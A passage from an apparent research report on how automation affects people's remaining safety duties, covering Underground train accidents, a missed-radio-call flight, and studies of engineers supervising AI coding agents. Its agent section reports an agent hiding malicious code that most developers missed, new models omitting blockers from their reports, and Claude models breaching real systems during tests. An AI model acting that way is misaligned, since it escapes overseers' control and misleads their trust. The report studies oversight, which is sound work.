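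People who were not controlling a train also missed Mitchell. The colleague who inspected his bag as a possible security threat did not look towards the track, but could not have seen Mitchell from there anyway. Six minutes later, a station manager and another operator examined the same bag and did not look either. The nearly empty platform may also have reassured the arriving operators, because London Underground considers people falling directly in front of a train to be the main danger on arrival.

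London Underground also barely checked the lookout duty. It told operators in its guidance to respond to people on the line, but none of the three risk assessments covering the platform included an operator's lookout as a safeguard. Assessors did not check whether operators under ATO paid full attention at the end of a line. The bank employees who spent their freed time on whatever raised their performance scores would have had little reason to spend it on such a duty.

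### Coats in the doors at Archway and Chalk Farm

ATO does not close a train's doors. On the Northern line, the operator watches the platform edge on a monitor about 10 by 15 centimetres, closes the doors and checks the platform edge again. The operator then makes a final check before starting and keeps watching as the train leaves. A blue "pilot light" comes on when the doors have closed, but it can come on with something thinner than 11 mm caught between them. RAIB's *Trap and drag accidents at Archway and Chalk Farm stations* (2024) describes two accidents in 2023 in which the doors trapped a coat and the light still came on.

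At Archway on 18 February, a door closed on a 101-year-old passenger who was still stepping off the train. The passenger pulled an arm free, but the coat stayed in the door. The train dragged the passenger about two metres, and the passenger broke a shoulder. The operator had been watching the monitor and knew the door had caught the passenger, but believed the passenger was now free. About 11 seconds after the operator pressed the button to close the doors, the train moved. Roughly four seconds later, the operator saw the passenger fall and braked.

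At Chalk Farm on 20 April, a passenger hurried down the stairs to a train, saw the doors closing and stepped back, but the doors caught the passenger's coat. The train dragged the passenger about 20 metres. The operator had started the train about one second after the pilot light came on, too soon for an effective final check, and did not learn of the accident for five days.

RAIB rated ATO as a possible factor in both accidents. It argued that operators have little to do between stations, then need to concentrate hard at each stop, and may do the door check out of habit instead. In the talk *Investigating human factors in PTI events*, RAIB inspector Steel (2024) adds that both operators had made shorter stops than average just before the accidents, which suggests that their actions had become automatic.

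Lateness may also explain the short stops. The train at Archway was running 36 seconds late and the one at Chalk Farm 75 seconds late, and the control system gives late trains the shortest permitted stop. A clock in the cab counts down to departure, and with 11 seconds left it sounds a tone and displays a prompt to start. London Underground's investigators thought that these prompts might compete with the door check for the operator's attention. ATO may therefore have harmed the check by helping to hurry the operators, as the theory of more output would predict, rather than by leaving them with too little to do. However, the Archway operator pressed the door-close button before the prompt appeared.

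The two accidents also differ in how well the operators checked. At Archway, the operator looked but may not have been able to see the trapped coat on the monitor, and wrongly believed that the pilot light would not come on if anything was caught. The door equipment partly automates the check for trapped objects, so trusting the light too much resembles automation complacency and the mistake of car owners who overestimate their blind-spot monitors. This error provides little evidence about duties that no machine performs.

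The Chalk Farm accident is better evidence of a neglected check, but the operator may have started looking at the monitor while pressing the button to close the doors, as London Underground suggested. A reconstruction also showed that someone in the passenger's position was hard to see on the monitor, even for people who knew where to look.

Operators also have reason to expect that a passenger caught in the doors will be unharmed. London Underground estimates that Northern line doors trap 67.5 passengers a year and that moving trains drag about 1.5 of them. An operator who has often seen people pull themselves free may stop treating a trapped passenger as a warning, with or without automatic train operation.

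### What London Underground did after Notting Hill Gate

Investigators had raised the problem of attention under ATO five years earlier, after the Notting Hill Gate accident. RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Notting Hill Gate station* (2018) reports that the train pulled a passenger, whose bag had caught in its doors, about 75 metres along the platform and another 15 metres into the tunnel. She spent about a month in hospital. The investigators thought the nature of the operator's task had probably kept him from consciously taking in what the monitor showed.

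They recommended that London Underground do more to help operators under ATO stay attentive. Their suggestions included more regular manual driving where feasible, extra tasks to keep operators' attention on the job, and an alert if an operator tried to start the train too early.

In response, London Underground taught operators how to scan the platform and gave them a "toolbox" of ideas for coping with underload, such as standing up or changing posture. It rejected regular manual driving because this could seriously disrupt the timetable. The safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, accepted the response and listed the recommendation as "Implemented" (ORR, 2019). It cited the posture changes and exercises, and London Underground's plans to monitor alertness with wearable technology.

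After the 2023 accidents at Archway and Chalk Farm, RAIB criticised London Underground for choosing measures that relied on individual operators doing better, and argued that changes to the whole system would have been more likely to succeed. It also said that a more effective response to the Notting Hill Gate recommendations could have dealt with one of the factors behind the accidents.

The criticism of the tips is reasonable, because an operator whose attention has drifted may not remember to use them. The case for manual driving is less clear. Operators would have a reason to look ahead while driving by hand, but the door check would stay the same. Investigators had no trial showing that operators check the doors better after a spell of manual driving.

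London Underground also considered fitting more sensitive door edges to the Northern line's trains. It estimated that this would cost about £15 million and bring safety benefits worth about £74,000 over 20 years. The benefit estimate may be too low, because RAIB found that London Underground had recorded the Archway passenger's injury as minor. But correcting one injury record is unlikely to make up the difference, since the estimated cost is about 200 times the estimated benefit.

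In 2024, RAIB made a new recommendation that London Underground review how underload affects safety-critical tasks such as the door check. A letter from the regulator dated 3 June 2025 lists the recommendation as "Open" (Stewart, 2025, *RAIB Report*). By then London Underground had completed three reviews of the problem and was deciding how to respond to their recommendations. It acknowledged that making operators aware of underload might reduce lapses but could not remove the risk, which concedes part of the criticism of its earlier approach. Work on technology to monitor operators' alertness had lost priority because the same team was preparing trials of platform safety technology.

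Between November 2024 and December 2025, London Underground gave updated training to its 3,500 operators. Transport for London told the coroner that falls onto the track are too rare to be used to measure the training's effect. It pointed instead to routine assessments in which operators watched both the platform edge and the track. Assessors have to be in the cab to see where an operator is looking, so operators know they are being assessed, and the results may not show what they do when alone.

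Software may eventually take over part of the lookout. In December 2025, London Underground began testing software at three Central line stations that searches camera images for people on the track. In the first phase, staff do not act on its alerts because the developers are still reducing false alarms.

In RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the chief inspector, Andrew Hall, makes much the same point as Bainbridge about the tasks that automation leaves to people, and attributes the pattern to decisions based on costs and benefits. He says the railway needs to consider this carefully and that London Underground has begun to do so.

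### Similar accidents on trains driven by hand

Operators make the same mistakes when driving by hand, so blaming ATO for these accidents would require evidence that they are less common in manual driving. RAIB's *Report 02/2026 Ickenham* (2026) describes a fatal accident on a manually driven stretch of the Metropolitan line in March 2025. A passenger fell onto the track at night, and a train struck the passenger less than two minutes later. The operator saw nobody, made a normal stop and set off again. The train then braked automatically because the passenger had come into contact with safety equipment under its last carriage.

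Investigators repeated the Stratford reconstruction at Ickenham with a similar object.

| | Stratford | Ickenham |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | ATO | By hand |
| Light | Overcast daylight | Night |
| Distance at which the operator first saw the object | 112 m | 67 m |
| Distance needed to stop | 40 m | 27 m |
| Time between those two points | Nearly 9 s | About 4 s |

The Ickenham operator had less time to see the passenger, who was also harder to see. By the time the train entered the station, the passenger had moved close to the platform wall, in the platform's shadow. The accident therefore does not show that an operator driving by hand is as likely to miss someone in daylight as an operator using ATO.

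Manual driving gives an operator other things to look at besides the track. The Ickenham operator was driving manually towards a red signal and had to stop within a small distance of the correct mark. The operator in the 2020 Waterloo accident was also driving manually and, according to RAIB, was concentrating on the platform and the stopping point. An operator watching a mark at the far end of a platform may overlook a dark shape beside the nearer rails, so manual driving probably helps the lookout less than the Stratford argument implies.

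Two RAIB reports describe similar door accidents. *Passenger trapped in doors and dragged at Wood Street station* (2022) concerns a London Overground driver who saw a woman close to his train and thought she was pressing the button to open the doors. Her hand was caught in them. Like the Archway operator, he believed that the indicator light ruled this out. He stopped after about 20 metres, and she was reportedly unhurt. *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026) concerns an Elizabeth line driver who closed the doors while people were still getting on and off, then set off without knowing that a passenger's hand was trapped. The train dragged the passenger about 12 metres.

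Drivers control their trains by hand at both places. The Elizabeth line uses automatic train operation (ATO) only in its central section, which does not include Ealing Broadway. At Bushey in 2018, a guard, who was not driving, wrongly trusted the door equipment. Staff can therefore miss a hand or coat caught in the doors even when ATO has not taken over the driving or left them with too little to do.

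These cases show that such accidents can happen without ATO, but ATO could still make them more common. Suppose 80% of departures were under ATO. If ATO made no difference, about 80% of accidents would happen under it. If it doubled the risk, the share would be about 89%. Telling these two possibilities apart by the usual statistical standards would take about 140 accidents. In the five years to 2025, RAIB completed only 19 investigations and shorter reviews of events involving moving trains and passengers or other members of the public, across all the railways and tramways it covers.

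London Underground's figures for dragging accidents are also inconclusive. They combine deaths and injuries into one number, counting a death as 1 and an injury as a fraction of that. Over five years, the total was 0.003 on both the Bakerloo line, where operators drive by hand, and the Jubilee line, which uses ATO. It was 0.008 on the Northern line and 0.1 on the Central line, which also use ATO. The Bakerloo line carries fewer passengers than the other three, and a single serious injury could greatly change any of these totals.

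Operators on lines with ATO sometimes spot people on the track. At Clapham South on the Northern line in September 2024, one operator did not see a fallen passenger while arriving, and the train struck the passenger as it left. About six minutes later, the next train's operator saw the passenger ahead and reported it. Trains on that line normally use ATO, but this was early on a Sunday, and operators sometimes drive by hand at weekends.

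The evidence therefore supports calling an effect of ATO on attention "possible". It is strongest for the lookout at the end of a line, where inspectors saw operators doing things that would be difficult while driving by hand. It is weaker for the door check, where poor camera views, time pressure and misplaced trust in the pilot light could explain the accidents on their own.

### Missed radio calls on Northwest Airlines flight 188

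On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188 was flying on autopilot from San Diego to Minneapolis with 144 passengers when its two pilots lost contact with air traffic controllers for about an hour and a quarter. They flew more than 100 miles past their destination. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots had been using their personal laptops, against company rules, while the first officer explained a new system for scheduling crews. Both pilots said they had heard talk on the radio, but they did not respond to the controllers' calls, and they missed text messages from the airline. They realised that something was wrong only when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. The aircraft then turned back and landed safely.

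The autopilot did not answer the radio, so listening for calls remained a separate duty for the pilots. They failed to do this, and they also failed to follow the flight's progress on their instruments, which was part of their monitoring duty. The NTSB attributed both failures to distraction by conversation and activities unrelated to the flight.

The autopilot allowed that conversation to go on for so long, though it did not cause it. Flying by hand would have forced the pilots to look at their instruments, because they would have had to keep correcting height and direction. It might have helped less with noticing radio calls. In Wickens's model, steering mainly competes for vision, while a conversation competes with radio calls for hearing and language. The pilots could therefore have had plenty of attention left for steering and still have missed their call sign.

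The incident fits Casner and Schooler's finding that pilots' minds wandered most when they were not operating the automation controls, and more when the flight was going to plan. The incident cannot show how much the autopilot increases the risk of missed calls, because airliners almost always cruise on autopilot and there is no comparable group of crews flying by hand.

### The school strike in Minab

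In the most serious case that may involve a neglected check, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes how Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). If people still had to confirm that the intelligence was current, the pace may have left them too little time for each target, as the theory of more output would predict. If they relied on Maven to confirm it, the failure would be closer to complacency.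 A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the time spent on each check is unknown, because many people may have worked at once and some checks may have been done earlier. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so there is no public basis for choosing between these explanations or for ruling out an error that people would have made without the system.

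## Studies of people who supervise AI agents alongside other work

Software engineers are the largest group of people who supervise AI agents at work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through its public interface. Engineers also keep safety duties of their own, so their work is a good place to study whether people neglect such duties while supervising agents. Most of the research, though, measures how well engineers supervise the agents and leaves out the rest of their job.

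### An overseer's day

An engineer who looks after a company's payment service might start the morning by assigning one coding agent to build a new page, another to fix a bug and a third to write some tests. While they work, she answers their requests for permission to run commands and their questions about what the page should do. When an agent finishes, she reads its report and checks its code. In between, she reviews a colleague's proposed change to the service, installs a security patch and responds to any alarm that payments are failing.

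Running three agents at once is realistic. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 14 Microsoft researchers and developers who regularly run several agents described their habits, and eight of them usually ran three. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

| Part of the job | Kind of duty |
|---|---|
| Writing and running code | Automated task |
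| Answering permission requests, reading reports, checking the agents' code | Monitoring duty |
| Reviewing code that a colleague's agent wrote | Monitoring duty |
| Reviewing code that a colleague wrote by hand | Adjacent duty, unless a review tool does part of it |
| Installing security patches | Adjacent duty, if no agent does it |
| Answering alarms from the live service | Adjacent duty |

The table lists code review twice because the kind of duty depends on who wrote the code. Engineers reviewed changes their colleagues wrote by hand long before agents existed. When a colleague's agent wrote the change, the reviewer is monitoring a machine, even though someone else started it. At one company described below, agents or other AI tools wrote about 90% of changes by April 2026, so most code review there had become monitoring.

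The engineers interviewed also typically started a second or third agent while waiting for the first. One said he was "trying to keep them and myself busy", and another contrasted this with the old habit of idling while a computer prepared code to run. Engineers could also use that idle time to review a colleague's change. The economists' theory predicts better work on the remaining tasks if workers spend the freed time on them, but these engineers spent much of it on more agents. They are therefore more likely to be overloaded than underloaded. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar point about a single agent, whose user must pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time.

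### How often people approve what an agent asks

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

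A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything, but people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

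The decline may reflect growing complacency, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose files a command might delete. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that people do this job badly. Still, these weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain a figure as low as 13.6%.

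Anthropic's usage data suggest that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have stopped checking each step in advance and begun to intervene when they saw a reason to.

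Whether this is complacency depends on how often the agent makes a serious error and how many of those errors the interruptions catch. Many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. In 32% of all interruptions the user was supplying missing information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions to check.

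All of these figures concern the monitoring duty. The logs cover only what happens inside Claude Code, so they can't show whether a user spent the time between requests installing a security patch or watching a film, as many of the Leeds drivers did. Anthropic does report that, among business customers, users of the automatic check submitted about 25% more code changes. They had chosen to use it and may have been more productive anyway. If the check caused the increase, they spent at least some of the time it freed on producing more code, which gave their colleagues more to review.

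### Errors that an agent does not report

An overseer also has to catch mistakes in finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and some had evidence of the defect but misread it. Similarly, the students in Manzey's control-room experiment opened the readings that contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

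Long and colleagues cite a larger experiment in which an agent hid malicious code in its work. Of more than 100 developers, 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring program displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not given the warning much thought.

Agents' reports can make this duty easier or harder. In November 2026, OpenAI published test results for two new models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In two tests, the models failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. On most other alignment tests they did about as well as the predecessor, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex.

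If an agent doesn't mention an obstacle, its overseer has to find it by checking the work, which adds to her monitoring and could take time from her other duties. Fewer improper actions, on the other hand, would leave her with less to catch. OpenAI scored the models and not the people who supervise them, so any effect on overseers is a guess.

People who supervise several agents can also have difficulty noticing when one of them needs an answer. One engineer interviewed by Long and colleagues sometimes missed an agent's alert when absorbed in another agent's work. Others found that an agent had been waiting on a question nobody had seen. An engineer absorbed in an agent's work might also be slow to notice an alarm from the live service, though companies usually make such alarms harder to miss.

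Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans the agents' work and shows which agent needs attention. They tested it on 16 researchers and engineers from their company, who each spent 20 minutes on one small project with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
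| Participants who finished all six tasks | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

Participants also said they put less effort into keeping track of the agents, but they did not reliably feel more in control of them. They again used some of the saved effort to run more agents, as they were meant to, since the experiment gave them nothing else to do. To keep attention on coordination, the researchers had left out reviewing code and merging it into the main version. The experiment therefore did not test whether easier supervision helps people with their other work. It also had no condition in which people worked without agents.

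### Code review after agents arrive

Code review is the best-documented duty in an overseer's day because companies keep detailed records of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. Developers roughly reached it ten months later. The company gave the researchers its data but took no part in the analysis.

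The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Software reviewed about 84% of changes by the end, up from about 19%.

The percentages show only part of what happened, because the total number of changes grew so much. The following table applies them to a company that began with 100 changes a month, assuming the earlier percentages held in early 2025.

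| Changes a month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A human commented on it | 39 | 65 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers looked at more than twice as many changes as before and commented on about two-thirds more, but the number of changes that no human looked at rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment doubled. These results are close to what the theory of more output predicts.

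The theory also predicts that more faults will get through, but the evidence, though limited, is reassuring. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Automatic review may have caught faults that people no longer caught, or human reviewers may never have caught many. However, a security hole can go unnoticed for years, and until someone notices it, the change that created it is unlikely to be reversed. He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage.

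Most of these reviews were of AI-written code, so they belong to the monitoring duty. He et al. also compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that those the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the rest. Human review fell sharply overall, so it probably fell for handwritten changes too. If so, people did less of an adjacent duty, reviewing handwritten code, because AI had multiplied the work around it and not because they trusted the AI's code more.

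This inference is limited because the labels may have missed some changes that AI helped to write, and software was reviewing the handwritten changes too. Late in the period, the company also began to let software approve some changes automatically, and engineers who followed that policy were not neglecting their duties.

Supporters of such policies think human review is obsolete. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can find defects, enforce style and spread knowledge through a team more cheaply than human reviewers can, and that compulsory human review delays work while only appearing to provide assurance. The figures on reversed changes are compatible with that view, but they cover only one company.

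They also depend on telling human comments from automated ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that automated comments can make review look more thorough than it is. At He's company, review software wrote about half of all comments, so counting those as human would have hidden much of the decline.

### What reviewers say

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The survey included questions about whether certain problems had become more or less common since people began to write code with AI. The rows below give some of the answers, each from 242 to 322 people.

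| Statement | More often, or agree | Less often, or disagree | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted to | 47% | 19% | Yes |
| Code review leaves me more mentally drained | 56% | 24% | Yes |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% | Yes |
| Review affected my other job responsibilities | 32% | 21% | No (*p* = 0.10) |
| The change's description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% | Yes |
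| The author's revisions did not address my comments | 24% | 31% | Yes |

Descriptions have improved, probably because AI writes them readily, and authors deal with comments somewhat better. Of the respondents, 78% said their own use of AI for reviewing had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. 71% said they now concentrate more on larger questions, such as whether a change has the right design. That fits the theory of freed capacity, since software that catches small slips leaves a reviewer more attention for the rest. But interviewees also said they made this shift because they no longer had time to read every line.

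The row about other job responsibilities is the most relevant to adjacent duties. Of those who answered, 28% said that review affected their other work at least half the time. In the interviews, one developer said he kept hearing colleagues ask, "When do I do my own work?" Respondents were not asked which responsibilities suffered or how, so the effect could have been a late feature or an ignored security warning. The change since AI arrived was also not statistically significant.

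About 9% of the people who received the survey answered it, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, which would make the results overstate the burden on reviewers. The researchers themselves had little reason to exaggerate that burden, since three of the four work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and the fourth did the research as an intern there.

Reviewers who used AI themselves reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, most likely because people with heavy workloads had more reason to try it.

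### Fatigue, errors and longer hours

A tired overseer might do every duty worse, including those that don't involve an agent. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known evidence on fatigue, a survey of 1,488 American workers at large companies. Several of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity.

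About 14% of workers who used AI reported mental fatigue from using it, and 18% did in software engineering, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Overseeing AI was the most tiring way of using it. Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those who did little.

Surveyed workers who reported brain fry also reported making 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones than those who did not, according to *Harvard Study Flags 'AI Brain Fry'*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. These are workers' own estimates, and the summary does not separate errors in supervising AI from errors in other work. Having too much to do may also cause both the errors and the brain fry. Even if brain fry caused the whole difference, major errors among all AI users would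 be only about 5% higher than if nobody had it, because it affected only about one worker in seven.

The same survey found that workers who used AI to take over repetitive tasks reported less burnout, a longer-lasting exhaustion that builds up over months. Brain fry seems to be brief. "When they take a break, it goes away," said Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, one of the researchers, in Isarta's *Brain Fry*.

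Isarta also reports how workers rated their own productivity on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.3 for those who used one AI tool, 3.8 for two, 4.1 for three and 3.7 for four or more. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, writes that productivity "plummeted" with the fourth tool, but people with four or more still rated themselves higher on average than those with one. The survey was done at one point in time, so it can't show what happens when someone adds a tool.

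Rogelberg describes another study, in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months at a technology company with about 200 employees. They concluded that AI made work denser and longer instead of freeing time. AI let employees take on more, which led to more burnout and weakened the boundary between work and the rest of life.

He and colleagues found a milder version of this in timestamps, which don't rely on memory. After AI arrived, developers were active on about 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Managers' code output rose most, by about 86%, and managers also tend to have the most duties other than writing code. The records cover only code, so they can't show whether the extra time came from those duties, from idle moments or from the managers' evenings.

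### Adjacent duties with and without agents

None of these results compares how well people do a specific adjacent duty with and without an agent. The results on code review come closest, but the duty itself was changing as agents wrote more of the code and software took over part of the reviewing. The research on overseers includes no measurements for security patches or alarms.

Some recent experiments have part of the design needed to measure how automating one task affects a person's other duties. In *Sidekick* (2026), people did sums by hand while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and made two deliberate errors. The sums are an adjacent duty, and catching the errors is a monitoring duty. If people also did the sums while filling in the spreadsheet themselves, comparing their scores in the two conditions would show the effect of handing the spreadsheet to an agent.

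The researchers had to set the penalty for missing the agent's errors carefully, because people in pilot studies overlooked the errors when it was small and preferred not to use the agent when it was large. This supports the view that people pay attention to what they are rewarded for, as they did at the Latin American bank. If a company punishes engineers for missing agent errors but doesn't notice when security patches are late, its engineers will probably watch the agents and delay the patches.

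*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compares working alone with overseeing an agent, but it tests a different kind of duty from those left to people after automation. Each participant did eight tasks on websites alone and oversaw an agent doing another eight. The sites used manipulative designs, such as ones that might lead a customer to buy something by accident. Avoiding these designs is part of the browsing that the agent had taken over, so an overseer who fails to notice one has missed an error by the agent.

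Alarms would make a better test. The software that sends them generally records when each alarm went off and when an engineer responded, so the researchers would not have to stage anything. A company could choose at random the weeks in which engineers on call may run agents. If engineers answered 90% of alarms within five minutes without agents and 85% with them, detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 680 alarms in each condition, which a large company could collect quickly. The researchers would also have to count the alarms, because agents that produce more code may produce more faults, and an engineer with twice as many alarms could be slower for that reason alone.

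Without such a study, individual failures are easy to misread as neglect. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Confirming that a test system is cut off from the outside is an ordinary set-up check, and it was an adjacent duty if people had to do it by hand.

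There is no evidence that automation caused the lapse. Engineers misconfigured networks long before they had agents to supervise, and no public account describes what else the people responsible were doing at the time. The open connection was only part of the cause. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

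## Measures for protecting the duties that stay manual

Companies that give their engineers AI agents have to decide how to protect the rest of the engineers' work before anyone has measured whether it suffers. Airports, hospitals and simulator laboratories have tried several measures that might help. Most of the tests scored how well people caught a machine's errors or found the targets the machine was built to find, so applying the results to the duties that stay manual takes some guesswork.

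### Handing the task back for a while

*Adaptive automation* moves a task between person and machine during the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a simple form of it in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. In three 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, people did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed. People caught few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. Everyone in one group then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been catching too few failures did so. After the computer resumed monitoring, both groups caught more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

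The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual spell, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. The improvement was also in the monitoring duty. A train operator should keep a better lookout during a spell of manual driving, but the habit of looking ahead may not last once automatic driving resumes. Regular manual driving would also reduce output, which is why London Underground rejected it. An option that loses less output may be to leave the person one step of the task permanently, as in Hancock's partial automation, where pilots kept the weapon release.

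A computer can also take over part of a task when the person's performance on an adjacent duty starts to drop. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) describes an experiment in which 40 students directed simulated air traffic while watching a set of gauges. For 32 of them, the computer took over part of the traffic task when their gauge score fell below their own practice level, and handed it back when the score recovered. During the automated minutes, students watched the gauges better if the computer searched for aircraft or carried out their decisions than if it analysed the traffic. The analysis appeared on extra displays, which may have drawn their eyes away from the gauges. But students with the analysis aid also had six aircraft to handle at once instead of five, so they may have been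 busier.

### Breaking up quiet work

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* recommends reducing automation when work goes quiet, to avoid underload. This requires a threshold for when work is too quiet, which Young calls elusive. On the railway, neither the inspectors nor London Underground had a trial showing that extra tasks or tips for staying alert improve the door check or the lookout. Such a trial could use a train simulator to stage a trapped coat or a person on the track after an hour of uneventful stops. An extra task could make the operator's checks worse if the operator is still doing it when the train reaches the platform.

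Airports limit how long a person does one job at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that the EU allows screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over longer periods. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on aviation security research, cites a study in which screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. Rotating staff requires several trained people in one place, so it doesn't work for a train operator alone in a cab.

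### Planting test items

Real bombs are so rare in luggage that screeners and their employers cannot judge from real cases how well the screeners detect them. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that adds prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the screen shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the planted image removed.

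In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats from four years at one European airport, where 2.9% of bags had one. Screeners who found more planted threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one planted threat in six lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, which made it easier to spot. They estimated that correcting this would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

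Judging an individual screener takes many test items. With about 100 items per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 items on average.

Planted items can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T, in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped students find more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms, though they took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T. All 50 added displays contained a T for about half of the students, and 25 of them did for the rest. In a later experiment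 with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind was planted. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at items resembling the planted targets but did not inspect more items overall.

If an employer plants faults only in the machine's work, people may get better at finding those faults but no better at anything else, including adjacent duties. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which showing a water bottle in 44% of luggage images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. The planted items have to resemble what the adjacent duty is meant to catch. For duties away from a screen, such as searching bags by hand, the nearest equivalent is a covert test.

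Another drawback is false alarms. Chen and Howe compared screening by two people with screening by one person who also received many planted targets, keeping the number of images per person the same. In the more realistic of their two experiments, planted targets led people to report more real targets but also more false ones, and people were about equally good at telling real from false under both methods. The researchers advised against a clinical trial. In another set of experiments, short bursts of frequent targets were the only one of seven remedies that helped people find rare targets, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that they also increased false alarms. Extra false alarms matter less where checking again is easy. Reopening a train's doors takes a few seconds, while recalling a healthy woman after a mammogram means further tests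 and worry.

### Checklists

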